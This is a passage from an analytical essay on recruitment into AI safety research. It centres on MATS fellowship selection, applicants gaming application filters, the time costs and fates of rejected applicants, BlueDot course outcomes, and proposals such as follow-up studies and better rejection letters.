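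Kidd cited the fall in MATS's acceptance rate since 2022 and said that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had consistently risen. Habryka replied that he would expect the acceptance rate to fall, because a more prestigious programme attracts more people who want the prestige. Kidd agreed that the falling rate alone wasn't evidence against Habryka's view.

The mentor ratings don't support a consistent rise either. MATS found that the average rating barely changed over the last three cohorts to finish before Kidd wrote, though he may also have been thinking of earlier cohorts. Coding scores may well have risen, but MATS found no sign that fellows with higher scores get better mentor ratings. Higher scores would mainly show that fellows had become better coders, which Habryka doesn't dispute.

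Habryka suspected that if ratings had gone up, it was because more mentors now want machine-learning skill and MATS has become good at finding it. He asked for ratings broken down by mentor. Comparing how the same mentors rated successive cohorts would show whether the change came from the fellows or from the mix of mentors. MATS also collects separate scores for the four parts of the rating, but its analysis of trends gives only the combined average for each cohort. If Habryka is right, separate averages should show scores for research execution rising and scores for AI safety knowledge falling. They might not settle the question, though, because MATS found that mentors' four scores are mostly correlated.

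A short exam would test Habryka's claim about what fellows understand. Lermen suggests asking applicants to explain, without internet access or a language model, why training by trial and error might lead an AI system to seek power, or why something smarter than humans would be dangerous. MATS could ask departing fellows the same questions. For now, the only evidence is people's impressions. Kidd thinks Habryka's claim is wrong. Lermen calls it "sadly somewhat true", because some people in his second cohort seemed never to have thought about the danger, but he says most were very concerned. When he polled the cohort about Eliezer Yudkowsky's forthcoming book on the subject, a significant minority appeared to have pre-ordered it.

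Lermen guesses that quality fell slightly between his two cohorts. The earlier one had more people who impressed him a lot, but also more who were very incompetent. One person's memory is weak evidence, and Lermen had two more years of experience by the second cohort, so he may have been harder to impress. But someone who replied to him suggested, plausibly, that MATS may once have selected for interest in an obscure subject and now selects for coding skill, which would raise the average while reducing the number of outstanding people.

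Suppose an early cohort has 60 fellows whose ability averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a later one has 100 fellows who average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. If fellows with an ability above 3 are outstanding, the early cohort has 1.4 outstanding fellows on average and the later one has 0.6. Kidd would be right that the typical fellow had improved, but if the heavy-tails argument is right, the early cohort could still have achieved more.

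### Applicants who learn what selectors reward

Habryka objects to relying on filters mainly because people respond to them. He argues that if the field attracts many people and then rejects most of them, some will feel that it owes them something and become adversaries. They will learn to look like good candidates, which makes every signal less reliable, and some may organise to lower the field's standards. He compares this to elite universities, which face pressure to relax admissions and inflate grades, and to a used-car market, in which buyers who can't recognise a bad car stop trusting the good ones.

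Kidd replied that rejected applicants hadn't put much pressure on MATS to lower its standards, though he said this might change with time. Another field-builder pointed out that investment banks, consulting firms and trading firms also face crowds of ambitious applicants and still do well. Trading firms, though, find out fairly soon if their hires can't trade. The field-builder acknowledged that AI safety has poorer feedback, which makes it harder to tell who is working on the problem and who is only trying to look good.

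Gaming has to be quite severe before it cancels the benefit of a larger pool. In the earlier fellowship example, with a validity of 0.5, doubling the pool with equally able people raised the fellows' average impact from 2.98 to 3.71. Now suppose that some applicants present themselves better than others, and that this skill is unrelated to research ability. If it accounts for a share g of the variation in scores, validity falls to

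r × √(1 − g).

When g is 15 per cent, validity is 0.46 and the larger pool gives an average of 3.40, so the fellowship still gains. When g reaches 35 per cent, validity is 0.40 and the average falls back to 2.98. Gaming would do more damage if weak applicants put the most effort into it, and less if good researchers also tend to be good at applications.

No one has measured g for MATS, but there is some evidence of gaming. To find out whether applicants care about the problem, MATS asks them, among other things, why they put certain AI risks at the top of their list. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that an AI-text detector flagged 22 per cent of the explanations given by 1,977 applicants. The detector also flagged about half of the answers to two written questions on technical governance. Some of these flags are probably wrong.

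Streams ranked 5.1 per cent of applicants whose explanations were flagged as AI-written, compared with 9.7 per cent of those whose explanations appeared to be their own. Reviewers may have noticed and disliked AI-written text, or weaker applicants may be more likely to rely on AI. The lower rate is mildly reassuring in either case.

The research-taste test is more worrying, because the 24 people whom MATS caught misusing AI scored about as well as the top group. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that streams disregarded the scores once they had evidence of cheating, but they could do this only for people who were caught. If MATS caught half of the cheaters, another 24 people would have had similar scores and could make up more than two-fifths of the 55 people in the top group.

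Returning applicants could help show how much people learn about the application form. They may do better than first-time applicants partly because they know the form, but MATS notes that people who came close to getting in may also be more likely to reapply. MATS could compare the mentor ratings of returning and first-time fellows who had similar application scores. If returning fellows had mainly learned how to apply, mentors would rate them lower. The summer 2026 form didn't include a question about which earlier cohort people had applied to, so MATS can't easily tell how much their applications had changed.

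If gaming is getting worse, application data should also predict mentor ratings less well over time. MATS reports that the data predicted ratings less well in winter 2025–26 than in the previous summer, but the samples were so small that the difference could easily be chance. The applicant pool had also shrunk slightly. Summer 2026 will be a better test because applications rose sharply.

A stricter filter could also make people more tempted to game it, by making the programme more prestigious. MATS reports that the 123 alumni who answered its survey most often said the programme had helped them by providing connections and strengthening their CVs, more than by directly teaching them skills. Alumni who answer such a survey are probably more successful than average. Still, a fellowship that is valuable mainly for the contacts and the credential gives people who don't care about AI safety a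 reason to apply.

### Selecting for one kind of work

Kidd accepted Habryka's guess that more and more mentors care mainly about research execution, usually in machine learning, but he saw this as a good thing. He thought that mentors who do good technical research generally want people who can carry out experiments, and that fellows can pick up strategy and research taste on the job. Habryka agreed that people can often learn these things at work, but doubted that they can learn to care about the danger. He also argued that large employers create pressure to train people for junior roles, even if the field needs leaders more.

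Stricter selection can't settle this disagreement, because each side would use different criteria. Mentors naturally choose people who will help with their own projects, but that doesn't guarantee the field a good mix of researchers. One of Lermen's readers defended the present approach by arguing that senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out. Another replied that this was already true several years ago, and that the field still needs people who can judge which projects are worth doing.

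A MATS mentor in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* had looked at the posters at the end of a recent cohort and found most of the projects shallow. The mentor accepted that three months is a short time for deep scientific work, but saw few projects even heading in that direction. Fellows need something they can show to employers, so a mentor who tells them to think carefully is asking them to risk their careers. The mentor had once spent a three-month internship mostly thinking, producing little except some blog posts, and believed this had led to deeper work later. For the next cohort, the mentor chose people who seemed happy to do the same.

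An applicant with no doctorate or coding skills described the same problem. They found it very hard to identify mentors who would let them think about intelligence in general, because most seemed to want to test specific hypotheses.

Independent experts could check the claim about shallow projects by rating posters from the summer 2025 MATS cohort alongside projects from earlier cohorts, without knowing which cohort each came from. MATS (2025) put the posters from that cohort of 98 fellows and 57 mentors online. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, and one mentor's impression of a poster session can't show whether depth has declined.

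There is better evidence that different kinds of research need different people. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* fits a separate statistical model to each of three groups of streams. The table shows the results converted to odds ratios. A value of 2 means an applicant one standard deviation stronger in an area has twice the odds of being on a stream's ranked list, if everything else is equal.

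| Area | Weight in MATS's composite | Interpretability | Dangerous capabilities | Control and oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research skills | 50% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| ML engineering | 17.5% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Software engineering | 10.5% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | 7% | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Soft skills | 15% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Mathematics is the strongest predictor for interpretability streams but makes up only 7 per cent of the composite score that normally decides which empirical applicants reach a stream. An excellent mathematician with little engineering experience could therefore miss the cutoff even if interpretability mentors would have wanted them. Raising the cutoff would make this more likely.

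These estimates are rough because each group of streams ranked only 41 to 60 people. MATS also writes that control streams count mathematics strongly against applicants, but its table shows a slight preference for it. The differences between groups are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain.

MATS also changes the kind of research it supports through its choice of mentors, which has little to do with how strictly it selects fellows. One of Lermen's readers estimated that between a third and a half of projects in the fifth cohort, in winter 2023–24, were on mechanistic interpretability. After that cohort, MATS said it would reduce interpretability's share, support mentors in AI governance and screen more applicants for software engineering skills. The reader approved of the move away from interpretability, and worried that the field would be worse off if MATS had kept sending strong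 engineers into one area who lacked the skills to judge it. Another commenter complained that MATS had dropped mentors who worked on the hardest problems. Kidd said that this referred to two people who both did important work, and that MATS had consulted experts before making a difficult decision.

Chris Clay, who compiled the career data on nine fellowships, argues more broadly that AI safety mostly trains researchers, even though it has a greater shortage of managers, advocates and people who can work with governments. Of the more than 20 full-time fellowships he counted, only three were for non-researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2 per cent of applicants. People who want other roles therefore try to qualify as researchers first. Clay suggests that someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might be among the best 1 per cent at advocacy.

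Suppose a research fellowship perfectly identifies the top 5 per cent of researchers, and an advocacy organisation recruits only from them. If research and advocacy ability are unrelated, the organisation misses 95 per cent of the best advocates. If the two have a correlation of 0.5, it still misses nearly two-thirds of the top 1 per cent of advocates. Improving the fellowship's selection of researchers wouldn't help, because it is already perfect.

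Clay cites a survey in which 25 leaders in effective altruism considered leadership, policy expertise and media skills the most valuable to recruit for. Kidd partly agrees with him, since the main argument of his post is that the field gives too much status to researchers and too little to founders. But he also says that about 10 per cent of MATS alumni have founded something, so research fellowships do produce some people for other roles. (He thinks most of them already wanted to.)

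The most persuasive objection to Clay came from someone with a lot of hiring experience. They would rather promote a researcher to manager than hire a manager with no technical background, because they can teach a researcher to manage people but can't teach a manager enough to set research priorities. The shortage of senior supervisors that MATS found in its interviews also supports this view. It is evidence for Clay's claim that the field lacks managers, but it doesn't suggest that managers should skip research training. His argument is stronger for advocacy and media work, where technical judgement matters less. Testing it would require comparing how well people with and without research fellowships perform in those jobs, and nobody seems to have done that.

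### Motives and culture outside the programmes

In an older forum discussion, one participant was happy to help anyone who sincerely wanted to work on AI safety, whatever their skills, but distrusted growing the field through incentives such as credibility and prestige. Prestige attracts people who don't much care about the problem, and it can tempt people already doing useful work to pursue status instead. Selection may keep out some of those newcomers, but it doesn't stop existing researchers from pursuing status. Someone replied that prestige can do good too, because some people with the right motives are too agreeable to join a field before it becomes respectable.

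MATS tries to select for motives by comparing each applicant's ordering of AI risks with its own. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports an AUC of 0.65 for the resulting score in predicting which applicants streams rank, or 0.61 among empirical applicants who reached the streams. The same analysis mentions a memo arguing for filtering graduating fellows more aggressively for their commitment to AI safety. But an applicant can know the expected answer without believing it. One of Lermen's readers made the same objection to his proposed exam, and thought that MATS could find better tests of commitment without giving up much technical skill.

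People also disagree about which motives matter. Habryka wants researchers who care deeply about the risk of extinction. The mentor who criticised the posters prefers people who badly want to understand how intelligence works, and Habryka said he could become excited about a programme built around that motive. Others argue that someone indifferent to extinction can still build useful research tools out of curiosity or pride in their work. A sceptic replied that such a person could satisfy the same curiosity and earn more by making AI more capable.

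Culture can also change simply because a field grows too fast. One of Kidd's critics compared this to "Eternal September", a term for what happens when newcomers join an online community faster than it can teach them its norms. If a field grows by a factor of G each year and nobody leaves, the share of people who joined within the last t years is

1 − 1/Gᵗ.

Kidd estimates that the number of AI safety researchers grows by 25% a year, and he discusses growing the field 10- to 100-fold over eight years.

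| Growth of the field | Yearly factor | Joined in the last year | Joined in the last two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kidd's estimate for researchers | 1.25 | 20% | 36% |
| Tenfold in eight years | 1.33 | 25% | 44% |
| Hundredfold in eight years | 1.78 | 44% | 68% |

Strict fellowships can keep research organisations near the top row, where experienced people greatly outnumber newcomers. They can't do this for student groups, forums and introductory courses. Applications to fellowships are growing 1.8-fold a year, and if those wider communities are growing as fast, nearly half of their members have been there for less than a year. (This is only a rough guide, because many people apply several times and some never join a group.)

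The critic argued that people need good peers to develop. If local groups fill up with people who know little about the subject, promising beginners will learn less before they apply, and the fellowships will have weaker candidates to choose from. The critic also thought that the best people join a field because it has a high density of talent, not because it is large. Ngo's case for targeting the best people rests on a similar view of talent. If the critic is right, the quality of fellows would fall even if Kidd's filters worked as intended.

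Researchers could test this by comparing how many people went into good research jobs from student groups that grew quickly and from similar groups that grew slowly. MATS asks applicants how long they have been involved in AI safety, and it could publish the figures for each cohort. One commenter predicted that they would fall because people with a long-standing interest had already applied to earlier cohorts.

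Outreach can also change people's choices for the worse before any selection takes place. Another commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at workshops from 2018 to 2020. Their clearest influence was on a participant who had seemed uninterested in AI safety but whom they persuaded to work on it. A few months later, that person left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm, but warned that recruiters know little about the people they influence and have almost no control over what those people do next.

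Kidd's estimate that 2 per cent of alumni work on capabilities covers only people whom MATS selected and trained. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people. Even if the rate among them were a tenth as high, about 20 would have gone into capabilities work, more than twice as many as from MATS. Some would have done this work without the course, so measuring the course's effect would require comparing its participants with similar people who never took it.

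## What happens to the people who are turned away?

MATS made no offer to 2,077 of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026. The case for recruiting broadly assumes that turning away so many people has few downsides. That is roughly true for MATS, which used a language model for most of the early reading. But applicants spend hours on forms and tests, and the field is worse off if capable people conclude that they aren't needed.

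### The hours that go into applying

MATS told applicants that the general form would take one to two hours, which comes to about 2,200 to 4,400 hours for the whole pool. People who got further spent much more. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* describes one applicant who spent 18 hours on stream questions, a coding test and a work test after the general form. A summer 2024 applicant tracked 31 hours in total. Both got further than most applicants, so they probably also spent longer.

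If the 804 people who reached the streams in summer 2026 averaged ten more hours each, applicants spent between 10,200 and 12,400 hours in total on the round. That is about a fifth of the roughly 57,600 hours the 120 fellows work during the programme.

At $25 an hour, the applicants' time would be worth about $260,000 to $310,000, or 5 to 6 per cent of the cost of 120 fellows at Kidd's figure of $40,800 each. At $100 an hour, which is more realistic for experienced professionals, it would be between a fifth and a quarter of that cost. So applicants' time doesn't defeat the argument for a large pool, but it matters more when outreach attracts people with well-paid jobs.

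Few figures exist for how long reviewers spend on applications. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that two staff members took two weeks to evaluate 450 applications, or about 20 minutes per application if they did nothing else. At that pace, reading MATS's 2,203 forms would take almost 800 hours, and applicants spent roughly three to six times as long filling them in. BlueDot has since automated its evaluation, so the imbalance has probably grown. A programme that counts only its own staff time will tend to ask applicants for too much of theirs.

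Some of the time applicants spend is valuable even if they don't get in. Neel Nanda's stream requires 12 hours of research, or 1,200 hours for every hundred applicants, but applicants spend that time practising the work they hope to do, which teaches them much more than a coding test would. The winter applicant thought ERA's interviews were worthwhile in themselves because they involved hard questions about AI safety.

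ERA's application also took much less time. The winter applicant spent two hours on the form and another hour and a half in two interviews. ERA requested references only from people who had passed the first round.

The same person spent about 60 hours applying to seven programmes and received three offers, including one from SPAR that came almost by accident. SPAR first rejected them from every project. Two mentors who had interviewed them were surprised and got in touch, which revealed a misunderstanding about how the selection worked, but few rejected applicants have a mentor who will ask what went wrong.

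### Applicants who try again

Rejection does less harm if people can apply again, and many do. In summer 2026, returning applicants made up 26 per cent of MATS's pool but 46 per cent of the people whom streams ranked, according to the counts in MATS's analysis of returning applicants.

Mentors' decisions contributed at least as much to this gap as central screening did. On the empirical track, returning applicants were 1.6 times as likely as first-time applicants to reach the streams and, once there, 1.8 times as likely to be on a ranked list.

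Most rejected applicants don't seem to reapply, and the average one might not do as well as those who do. The four previous cohorts drew 4,812 completed applications, and only 567 people in the summer 2026 pool had applied before, about one for every eight or nine of those applications. (Some people applied more than once, and a few of the 567 may have applied before 2024.) MATS knows almost nothing about the people who didn't return. They may have found safety jobs, joined other fellowships or given up.

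Reapplying has become easier with three cohorts a year, and MATS lets people who applied earlier in 2026 pre-fill the form. For someone who narrowly missed a place and can wait, a rejection may mean a delay of a few months.

### Experienced people who can't find a way in

Experienced professionals are less likely to be able to wait. Two sets of interviews from 2026, both by the same team, describe what happens when they try to enter the field. For the first, the team contacted about 20 organisations about operations and management roles and reported on seven interviews (one a follow-up) and one written reply. The second covered 18 experienced professionals and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment.

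Most of the professionals came forward after reading the first article, so people with frustrating experiences were probably more likely to take part. The team also didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking. The interviews can therefore show how attempts to enter the field go wrong, but not how often they do.

The professionals averaged about 15 years' experience. Thirteen people called this the most complicated career change they had made, and seven felt that continuing was no longer sustainable. Five had started building something of their own instead. One person applying for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests.

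Seven interviewees complained about missing feedback. Without it, applicants can't tell whether they were rejected for a lack of skill, a badly worded CV or bad timing. Complaining is also risky in a small field. One person kept quiet about an organisation's hiring process because the organisation also acted as a reference.

Employers' accounts help explain why able people get stuck. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects job. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified to advance immediately. If all 20 could do the job, 19 would still be rejected, and their rejections would be almost no evidence about their ability.

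CVs can make a pool of applicants look stronger than it is. One organisation found that people with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. A recruiter met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs. Personal recommendations were the most common way into these jobs in the first set of interviews. Employers who can't trust written applications have good reason to rely on recommendations, but this leaves outsiders with few ways to prove themselves.

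Some of the filtering also looks mistaken. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, reported hearing from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. Yet the people Teichman interviewed for MATS named direct government experience as part of the main skills gap in governance work. Public health officials often have to act quickly on poor information, so it seems strange to assume they are rigid.

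For someone with a mortgage and children, a fellowship is a poor substitute for a job offer. For winter 2027, MATS asks for 40 hours a week for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, although some people can take part remotely or part-time. Taking part may mean leaving a permanent job for three months of work with no guarantee of anything afterwards. One field-builder defended such obstacles because they select for commitment, but then backed away from the argument because family responsibilities stop some people however committed they are.

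### Do fellowship graduates match the vacancies?

People who get into a fellowship can still face rejection when they look for a job. Teichman's 23 interviews give mixed evidence about their chances. MATS chose the organisations and included fewer governance ones, so the results are more informative about technical work than about governance.

For now, technical employers mostly want iterators, who can quickly run experiments within an existing line of research, and fellowships train people for this work. But most of the technical organisations expected connectors, who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI systems take over routine experiments. Employers also increasingly need amplifiers, who manage projects and turn technical results into policy or practice.

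Frontier AI companies also have vacancies for people who can put safety techniques into products, but few fellows can fill them. The work involves reducing harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. It usually requires years of software engineering experience, and companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers.

The mismatch is larger outside research. Someone who matches candidates with employers told the first interview team that about half the roles they filled each year were close to operations. Research fellowships turn away many people who might suit this work, and a rejection doesn't direct them to it. But one small research organisation said it had no shortage of operations staff because it had filled its last vacancy through a personal recommendation.

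Being turned down for a fellowship can also make the next application harder. Teichman's interviewees gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a recommendation from a researcher they trusted, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. They found ordinary academic references nearly useless because professors praise everyone. Applicants who narrowly miss a place lose the roughly three months that fellows get to earn a recommendation employers believe, and may fall further behind in the way Hepburn of AI Safety Support described.

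### What BlueDot's graduates do next

An introductory course can be worthwhile for people who never get into a fellowship. The best-documented case is BlueDot's 2022 alignment course, which rejected only 108 of its 450 applicants. BlueDot Impact estimates that 18 of the 342 people offered places were working on AI safety when they joined, and that 123 (about 36 per cent) were doing so roughly full-time by 2024.

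BlueDot credits the course with bringing in only about 20 of the 105 newcomers, who had expressed no interest in a safety career when they applied. The other 85 already wanted one, and BlueDot says the course helped them find good roles sooner. At about £440 per student, the course cost roughly £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20. That is cheap if BlueDot's estimate is right. The estimate depends partly on what alumni said about their own careers, and people can change their plans for many reasons in two years.

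These figures are less prone to response bias than those from an ordinary survey, because BlueDot also looked up each participant online. A survey alone would tend to miss people who had left the field and lost interest in answering. But BlueDot had to infer from profiles and blog posts whether someone's work was motivated by safety, and it had an incentive to conclude that the work was.

About one in seven of the larger group that 80,000 Hours counts now hold full-time safety jobs, a much lower share than in the 2022 course. Recent graduates have had less time to find work, and the early course probably attracted people who were already committed. If either explanation is right, the 2022 result is a poor guide to how broader recruitment would turn out.

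That leaves 219 people from 2022 who weren't working full-time on AI safety two years later. Some may have used what they learned in government or industry. Field-builders also hope that people like them will support sensible laws or challenge weak arguments that insiders no longer notice. Nobody seems to have measured these benefits. A course of 25 or 30 hours can be worth running even if it achieves only a little for each person, but BlueDot can't count every graduate as a success.

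### Nobody has followed the rejected applicants

BlueDot could have looked up the 108 people it rejected in the same way as the 342 it accepted. Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist, audited 17 other programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that none had published a follow-up of rejected applicants or any other comparison group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims about outcomes.

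She proposes comparing people just above an admission cutoff with people just below it. Someone who scores 71 is probably about as able as someone who scores 69, so a large difference in their later careers would suggest that the programme caused it. This method, called regression discontinuity, works best when admission follows a numerical score closely. MATS's mentors have a lot of discretion, so a simpler comparison of fellows with applicants who narrowly missed admission may be more practical there.

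One cohort would be too small for precise results. If MATS compared the 126 people it offered places in summer 2026 with the 63 on its waiting list, and about 70 per cent of them were working on AI safety 18 months later, it could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. With three such cohorts, it could detect differences as small as about 11 points. MATS would also have to account for anyone who later got in from the waiting list or by reapplying.

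The cost would be small. One commenter on the audit suggested paying rejected applicants $50 to say what they are doing now. Paying the 63 people on the waiting list and the 330 others whom streams had engaged with but not ranked would cost just under $20,000, about half the cost of one more fellow. Much of the information is already on LinkedIn. Programmes would need consent or another legal basis to use old applications in this way, but they could get consent from future applicants with a tick-box on the form.

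Kidd objected that good evaluators of AI safety work are scarce, and that admitting people at random would harm the field too much when it may have only a few years left. The second point is a reasonable objection to a randomised trial, but following up people MATS has already rejected wouldn't affect admissions. Kidd also says that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster. If so, a follow-up should record how long each group took to find a safety job, as well as whether they found one.

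If near misses do almost as well as fellows, rejection does them little harm, but the fellowship also adds little. If they do much worse, the fellowship is valuable, and each strong applicant rejected by mistake is a serious loss. In the earlier example with moderately accurate selection, about 37 of 60 strong applicants missed out. Thomas-Walters notes that 30 per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. This is some evidence for the first possibility, because people that determined might well have found another way into the field.

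### What might help

Better rejection letters would be the easiest improvement. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* draws on letters that its author and their colleagues received from more than 20 organisations, and on letters requested directly from some organisations. Almost all the letters encouraged people to reapply, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, which is frustrating advice for someone who has already taken its courses.

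The author distinguishes near misses from people who need more training, people who applied to the wrong track, and long shots. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter for cases like these, and it invites some overqualified applicants to teach. One person who reached the third stage at MATS received detailed comments on their work test, though a language model wrote much of the feedback. Horizon, which places people in US policy jobs, invites its best rejected applicants to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington and adds them to talent lists.

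Personal feedback takes staff time, but perhaps less than organisers fear. One fellowship that offered it received 23 requests and answered 19. Even a few links can help a rejected applicant. Coefficient Giving sent one mid-career grantmaker a thoughtful rejection letter that didn't suggest what to do next. A former classmate who worked there had sent the grantmaker a list of resources, and the grantmaker went on to take a BlueDot course, which they doubted they would have done otherwise.

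Feedback doesn't increase the number of places, so its main benefit is to help rejected applicants decide whether another 20 hours of applications would be worthwhile. Telling them clearly that they are unlikely to get in may therefore be more useful than encouraging them.

Sharing assessments would save time. Astra, a fellowship run by Constellation, accepts the coding scores and references that applicants have already submitted to MATS. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that fellowships write recommendation letters for strong candidates they can't take, so that other programmes can review them more quickly. The US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship went further, using a single assessment to make graduates eligible for jobs across federal agencies. AI safety has no central employer that could impose such a system.

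Shared scores also have a serious drawback. An applicant whom one programme underrates can currently get a fresh judgement from another. If every programme used the same score, they would all repeat the mistake, and several rejections would be no more informative than one. Programmes would save time with less risk if they shared references and factual records but judged applicants separately.

Programmes could also pay people for the longer tests. Paying each of the 804 people who reached MATS's streams $25 an hour for ten hours of assessment would cost about $200,000, as much as five extra fellows. That is a lot to spend on people who mostly won't get in, but it would give MATS a reason to drop uninformative tests. The four-week work trials that some employers suggested to Teichman would provide better evidence than a form. Paid trials would be open to people without savings, though someone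 with a permanent job would still struggle to get a month off.

Recruiters of mid-career professionals can sometimes avoid mass applications by inviting people directly. The organisers of Praxis used competition results to identify the best debaters of the past decade, invited them to two days of talks on AI safety, and are now helping interested attendees apply for positions. A field-builder wants to repeat this in other professions and follow it with career-transition grants and help finding co-founders. It is too early to tell whether this approach works. Critics doubted that a weekend could teach people how people in the field think, and direct invitations miss anyone whose achievements aren't public.

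New organisations would do more for people who are already trained, because they would add jobs. In 2023, a researcher who had recently started one guessed that there were two to 20 times as many people who could contribute as there were positions. The lower figure was for people who would be useful within a month, and the higher one was for those who would need up to half a year and good mentoring. He argued that funders should accept that many new organisations would fail, since most of their staff would otherwise have done no safety work. He based his estimate on impressions of hiring rounds and admitted to being biased.

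The usual reply is that new groups would lack experienced supervisors, who are already scarce. He suggested starting with two to five people who replicate or extend existing research while they learn to lead their own. This seems more promising for technical work with clear results than for research where choosing the question is the hard part. One of the professionals interviewed in 2026 worried instead that encouraging everyone to found something would leave the field with many small, disconnected projects while promising existing ones lacked staff.
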